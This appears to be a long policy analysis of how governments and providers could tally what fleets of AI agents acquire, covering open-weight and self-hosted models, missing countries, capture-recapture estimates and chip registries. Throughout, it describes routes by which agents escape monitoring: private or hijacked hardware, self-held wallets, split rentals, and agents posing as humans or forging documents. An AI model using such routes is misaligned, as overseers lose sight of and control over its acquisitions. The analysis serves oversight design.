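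On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

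None of these statements mentions regular exchange of usage records. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. A fleet of agents that bought all its computing power lawfully would probably never trigger an alert.

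The channel could still help after an incident if an alert included technical details such as a wallet address or a stolen credential. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations within a day once they compared such details. The other government could search its own providers' records for the same details and report how much the fleet had acquired from those providers. This would be close to Egmont's model, and both governments would have to agree to it.

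### Why states may refuse

Usage records have intelligence value because armed forces and spy agencies rent servers from commercial cloud companies, and a sudden rise in an unnamed customer's usage could reveal a new project. A government could remove its agencies from the records, but a rival might notice the gap by comparing the records with a data centre's known capacity. The Financial Stability Board met a milder version of this problem in derivatives, where firms said they could not get consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds to report their trades.

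Governments also want to protect their AI companies. A leading developer's chip rentals may reveal when it is training a new model and roughly how large that model is. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. In such a race, each side would lose by sharing its own figures, even though it would gain from seeing the other's.

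China has a particular reason to distrust a system that the United States might control. A cross-border total would expose Chinese companies that split their rentals to stay under the US remote-access threshold, so American officials could use a safety system to enforce export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how this suspicion affected talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap".

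America's allies have had similar worries. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, kept copies of its data at a centre in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained many of these records by subpoena, and newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe would no longer be copied to America. A 2010 agreement lets the Treasury keep requesting data, but Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each request first. Countries that share usage records would probably want a similar check, and would care a great deal about where the servers are.

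### What a missing country does to the total

If China refused to take part, the monitor would lose A's records but could still use the German payment records. B's $10,000 sale would match one payment, and the other $45,000 would appear as a payment to A with no matching sale. The monitor would still have the correct total in dollars but wouldn't know how much computing power it bought, because $45,000 buys 15,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour and 30,000 at $1.50. If the operator paid A from a Chinese bank instead, the monitor would see only the $10,000 and have no sign that anything was missing.

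A country can also share only some of its records. If China reported A's sales but not who A's customers were, the world total would be right, but the monitor could not assign the $45,000 to the operator.

The monitor also cannot correct for a missing country by scaling up. Suppose the participating countries supply 80% of the world's rented computing power. Dividing their combined total by 0.8 gives a fair estimate for the world if customers elsewhere behave similarly. But a group that moved all its purchases to the other countries would have a recorded total of zero, which scaling would not change.

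Participating countries could discourage such moves by selling advanced chips only to data centres that agree to report, much as the US remote-access rule already ties chip supplies to customer checks. That pressure depends on how much a country needs imported chips, and it will weaken as China makes more of its own.

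## Open-weight and self-hosted agents

Records can also be missing in countries that report everything. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, so its user needs no model API provider. A *self-hosted agent* runs on hardware that its user owns or rents, with no separate deployer. Many people run agent software on their own computer but have it send each request to a closed model at OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies then hold the same records as for any other customer, but more records are missing when the user also runs the model.

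### Where the model runs

The operator of the 400 agents in the earlier example spends $45,000 a month at cloud A and $10,000 at model API provider B. If it stopped buying from B and ran an open-weight model instead, the records that remained would depend on whose hardware it used.

#### On a rented cloud

The operator might rent extra servers from A for $6,000 a month and install the model on them. B then stops counting the operator's tokens, storing its prompts and monitoring it for misuse. A still knows who the operator is, which chips it rents and for how long, and the payment provider sees A's larger bill. The monthly total falls from $55,000 to $51,000 only because the operator is paying less.

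The count of computing power improves. B served many customers on the same chips, so nobody could work out the operator's share without B's help. Now every chip-hour is recorded on the operator's own account at A, although A usually can't tell that the chips are running agents.

Other companies host open-weight models and sell access to them through an API. Their customers leave the same records as customers of B, but the model's developer can't see the usage.

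#### On owned hardware

If the operator buys a server with eight H100 chips for, say, $300,000, the seller has an invoice and a delivery address, and the bank has a record of the payment. After that, the only regular bill is for electricity. Eight chips running all month supply 5,840 GPU-hours that no seller records. Renting those hours at $3 each would cost $17,520.

A monthly spending total therefore includes the $300,000 in only one month. To keep a total of chips held correct, the analyst must keep counting the eight chips until the operator sells or scraps them, but a private second-hand sale may leave no record.

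Smaller models don't require a special purchase. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If an agent runs on a gaming computer bought three years ago, the shop's record of that sale does not help anyone find the agent.

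The best open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Running it takes at least seven 80-gigabyte H100s, or a few high-end desktop computers that would run it slowly. An operator running 400 agents on a model like this has to buy or rent a noticeable amount of hardware.

#### On hardware used without permission

Agents can also run on a hacked computer, or on servers rented with a stolen password. In either case, there is no purchase, customer check or payment in the operator's name. If the password belongs to a cloud customer, the cloud company has a complete record of the chips, but under the victim's name. If the computer is in an office, the only traces may be the office's network logs and a higher electricity bill.

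In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models, and accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Nearly half could call tools. A stranger's agents could use the models on these computers for free, and only the owner's machine would have a record of it.

Breaking in is also getting cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An operator running GLM-5.3 privately could do this without any model API provider seeing it.

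Victims' records can still be useful when combined, because hijacked computers often contact the same server or use the same credential. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations this way. Egan and Heim also suggest that governments could search the dark web for people reselling large amounts of computing power, though this would miss thieves who use it themselves.

### Losing sight of use and losing sight of acquisitions

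| Where the model runs | What happens to records of its use | What survives of the acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud | Prompts, replies and token counts exist only in the operator's own logs | Customer's identity, chips, hours and payments |
| Owned hardware | The same, and nobody else records the chip-hours | The hardware sale and its payment, but often no link to agents |
| Hardware used without permission | The operator or the victim may have logs | Usually only the victim's bills and network logs |
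| Any of these, when the agent buys something else | The reason for the purchase may be lost | The seller's record and, usually, a payment |

The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that people can run copies of open-weight models "on private systems beyond monitoring". This is true of what the model reads and writes, but much less true of what an agent acquires, because the agent has to get servers, accounts and data from somebody.

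If the operator moves its model onto the server it bought, $10,000 of the $55,000, or about 18%, disappears from later monthly totals. Its agents still rent $45,000 worth of other servers from A. They may also buy domain names, phone numbers or a freelancer's time, and each seller records the sale no matter which model placed the order. The minimum record has no field for the model.

The losses are greater for questions that depend on logs. In the earlier example of thirty companies whose agents divided up a job, the deployers' logs were the only way to separate the $9,000 spent on the job from ordinary purchases. If all thirty companies hosted their own agents, an investigator would have to ask each one for its logs, which it might never have kept. This would not affect the totals for each owner.

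Sellers' records have gaps too. Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that some services can connect an action only to a pseudonymous internet user. Free accounts leave no payment record, and a payment from a self-held wallet may not include a name. An agent that stays on its owner's server and buys nothing won't appear in any seller's records. It could still do harm, for example by writing malicious software, but adding up acquisitions is not a way to detect that.

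### How much activity is out of sight

Nobody has measured what share of agent activity happens on private hardware. The available figures measure how often people choose open-weight models, how many people install agent software, and how good the models are.

#### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a model router. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, using records of the time, model, provider and number of tokens, without access to prompts or replies. This supports the view that a monitor can add up usage without reading the content. Open-weight models averaged about 27% of weekly tokens over the year to November 2025 and reached roughly a third by the end of that period.

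The share has since grown. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis for the market research firm Sacra, puts Chinese open-weight models alone above 50% in mid-2026. NeuronFeed, summarising a report by Mozilla, also says that open-weight models now account for most of OpenRouter's tokens. Asplund says the Chinese models have grown from "a small fraction" since March, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that they had already reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, so Asplund's figure for the current share is more believable than the speed of the rise.

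OpenRouter logs every request and sends it to a company that hosts the model, so all of these tokens are on record. Its figures therefore show how popular open-weight models are among its customers, but exclude people who run the models themselves.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) notes that developers who use closed models often buy directly from the companies that make them. It estimates, without giving a source, that OpenRouter carries only 1–2% of the world's tokens. If that is right, the open-weight third of its traffic in late 2025 was between 0.3% and 0.7% of all tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the platform a representative view of how people use models, which seems too generous given how much usage it leaves out.

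Token shares also overstate open-weight models' share of spending. In an AISI test, running 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. If a customer split its tokens equally between Opus and GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 would account for 35% of its spending. If it used DeepSeek instead of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek would account for only 1.4%.

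#### Self-hosted agent software

OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers, first appeared in November 2025 under another name. By early February 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they show interest rather than the number of running copies. By the end of January, a scan by Censys had found about 21,000 copies reachable from the internet. Such a scan misses every copy behind a properly configured firewall, which careful users are the most likely to have.

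Neither figure measures how much activity model API providers can no longer see, because many OpenClaw users connect it to a closed model. Their agents have no deployer, but a company such as Anthropic still processes every request.

#### How far open models lag behind

In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. How well that expectation holds today depends on how much capability an operator loses by switching to an open-weight model.

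In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. The average lag was six months on a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to have the higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

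The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The leading closed companies also do not release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, argues that standard tests may be a poor guide to everyday work because they run models in a very simple loop instead of the agent software they were trained to use.

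AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months applies only to cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. For most of 2025, the equivalent lag was six to ten months.

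Other assessments are less favourable to the open models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

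A lag of about half a year matters a lot to someone who needs the best available hacking agent, but much less to an operator whose agents rent servers, open accounts and write ordinary code. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Chan and colleagues' argument from capability is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024. Their other argument, that using a deployer is more convenient than running a system oneself, still applies.

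### Why a total can't simply be divided by coverage

Scaling up the recorded total to account for private hardware fails for the same reason as scaling it up to account for a country missing from the records. If records capture 80% of all acquisitions and add up to 80, the true total is 100 only if the missing acquisitions resemble the recorded ones. They won't if customers choose where to buy partly to avoid the records.

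Suppose ordinary customers acquire 90 units of computing power and 85% of it appears in the records, while evasive customers acquire 10 units and only 35% appears.

| Customers | True amount | Recorded | Recorded ÷ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 76.5 | 95.6 |
| Evasive | 10 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The overall estimate is exactly right, but the estimate for evasive customers, the ones a monitor most wants to find, is less than half the true amount. The correct total could therefore give the monitor false confidence.

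Coverage also changes when people react to monitoring. If the evasive customers move more of their agents onto private hardware, so that only 0.5 of their 10 units appears in the records, the recorded total falls to 77. Dividing by the old coverage gives an estimate of 96. Agents would appear to have acquired 4% less, perhaps because the monitoring had worked, when only where they ran had changed.

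Coverage also differs by resource. In the operator's case, moving to its own server removes all of its tokens from the sellers' records but only 18% of its monthly spending, so a single coverage figure would be wrong for both.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

The 80% has to be estimated, because records do not show what is missing from them. *Capture–recapture* is a standard statistical method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish there are by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

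For fleets of agents, the two lists might come from cloud companies and from payment providers. The estimate is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of fleets on the two lists and *m* is the number on both. If cloud companies list 8,000 fleets, payment providers list 5,000 and 4,000 appear on both, the estimate is 8,000 × 5,000 ÷ 4,000 = 10,000. The lists contain 9,000 different fleets between them, so about 1,000 are on neither.

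The method assumes that being on one list does not make a fleet more or less likely to be on the other. It also assumes that every fleet has the same chance of appearing on a given list, that the population does not change between the lists, and that the analyst matches the lists correctly. All of these are doubtful for agents:

- **Independence.** If another 3,000 fleets use private hardware and pay from self-held wallets, they appear on neither list. The estimate stays at 10,000 when the true number is 13,000.
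- **Equal chances.** A fleet that rents a thousand chips is easier to notice than one that rents four. Large fleets then dominate both lists, and the estimate is again too low.
- **A stable population.** A fleet may exist for one afternoon. If the cloud list covers Monday and the payment list covers Friday, many fleets had no chance of being on both.
- **Correct matching.** If the analyst misses 1,000 of the 4,000 matches because the companies recorded different names, the estimate rises to about 13,300.

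A third list, perhaps from internet scans, would let the analyst test whether some lists overlap more than chance would explain. The analyst would still learn nothing about fleets that avoid all three. Capture–recapture also estimates how many fleets there are, not how much they have acquired, so one very large hidden fleet counts the same as a tiny one.

Another approach starts from supply. If manufacturers have sold 100 units of computing power and reporting data centres hold 80, everyone else together holds at most 20. A group with 3 units in the records therefore has between 3 and 23, whether or not the unreported 20 resembles the reported 80. This range is wide, but it narrows as more data centres report. It does not account for chips the group has hijacked in reporting data centres, which are counted in the 80 but under the victim's name.

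### Remedies and their costs

#### Checks on large deployments

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that compute providers question customers with large deployments. This works best if operators prefer to rent computing power rather than own it. Chan and colleagues think renting may be cheaper, because cloud companies have economies of scale.

Such checks cover open-weight models on rented clouds, where most large private fleets would probably run, but not models on hardware the operator owns. Egan and Heim considered extending their customer checks to hardware suppliers and to companies that use their own chips, but thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to do so.

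They also warn that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to countries with lighter rules. The monitor would then lose a customer's entire record, not just the answers to a few extra questions. The wider objections to these checks as surveillance also apply here.

#### Services that refuse unidentified agents

If banks, websites and other services refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier, the restriction applies to agents on any hardware, even stolen hardware, because a service doesn't need to know where an agent runs to refuse it.

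An agent could respond by posing as a person. Services could then demand proof that a human is present, but agents may learn to pass such tests, forge documents or use stolen ones. Chan and colleagues think operators may still choose interfaces designed for agents, because they are convenient and efficient. The records would then still cover honest operators, as well as dishonest ones who don't want the extra work of passing their agents off as people.

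They are more worried about who issues the identifiers. If banks accepted only agents from a few certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if their logging was excessive or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Society would also depend more on a handful of companies, so a failure at one would do more damage.

One way to reduce this pressure is to require identifiers only where they matter most. Chan and colleagues give the example of scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and suggest that business use may deserve priority over personal use. If the goal is to add up what agents acquire, the requirement would instead start with sellers of computing power, model access and payment services, and could leave out most of the web.

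#### Free identifiers

People who host their own agents could also get identifiers without a deployer. Chan and colleagues compare this to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites and greatly increased the use of encrypted connections. Similar open-source software could let a hobbyist's agent identify itself to a bank.

Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. Agent identifiers issued this way would be as easy to create in large numbers as software keys. A free identifier helps add up what agents acquire across providers only if the issuer also verifies the person or company behind it, which costs money and reduces privacy. A public body could pay for the verification, so that identifying a self-hosted agent would cost no more than identifying one from a large deployer.

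Governments could encourage people to use such identifiers without requiring services to refuse those who don't. Chan and colleagues propose that courts and regulators consider compliance when deciding how liable someone is for an agent they deployed. US regulators already treat companies more leniently if they follow recognised security practices for health data. Lower liability would appeal to a business with assets to lose, but not to an operator who expects never to be identified.

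#### Chip registries

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip, from manufacture to disposal. The operator's eight H100s would stay on the operator's record after the month of purchase, which would fill the main gap left by owned hardware. A registry would also improve the supply estimate. Egan and Heim cite a count of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with capacity above 10 megawatts, and note that only a minority of them have AI chips and nobody knows exactly how many.

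The registry would show that the operator has eight chips, but not whether they run agents. It would also depend on owners to report resales, including those who bought their chips before it existed. A registry would not let anyone switch off a chip in a private building, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Chips from manufacturers in non-participating countries would be missing, and gaming cards are too numerous to track individually. A registry is therefore most useful for large fleets on good hardware and least useful for small models spread over thousands of ordinary computers.

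### When the rules push people out of sight

Each of these duties makes monitored services a little more expensive or unpleasant. Buying the $300,000 server instead of renting the same chips pays for itself in about 17 months, excluding electricity and maintenance. If compliance raised the rental price by 20%, that would fall to about 14 months. The difference alone would not persuade many companies to buy, but it might persuade one that was already close to buying or that dislikes having its usage reported.

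Some customers will leave providers for legitimate reasons. A hospital or law firm, for example, may move its agents onto its own hardware to keep its data private. Once many ordinary businesses do this, self-hosting will no longer be a useful warning sign, and operators with something to hide will be harder to identify. Some self-hosting is also beneficial. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

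Rules that apply only to closed models give operators more reason to switch to open ones. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently does not yet cover open ones. A reporting duty based on how much computing a customer buys would treat the two more equally. If cloud companies reported every customer who exceeded the same number of chip-hours, an operator would gain nothing by replacing B's closed model with an open one on A's servers.

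Even a neutral reporting duty would be easier for large deployers to bear. A reporting system that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 10% at one with $5 million. Small hosting companies might close or sell to larger rivals. Totals would then be easier to compile because fewer companies would hold the records, but customers who distrust those companies would have few alternatives except their own hardware.
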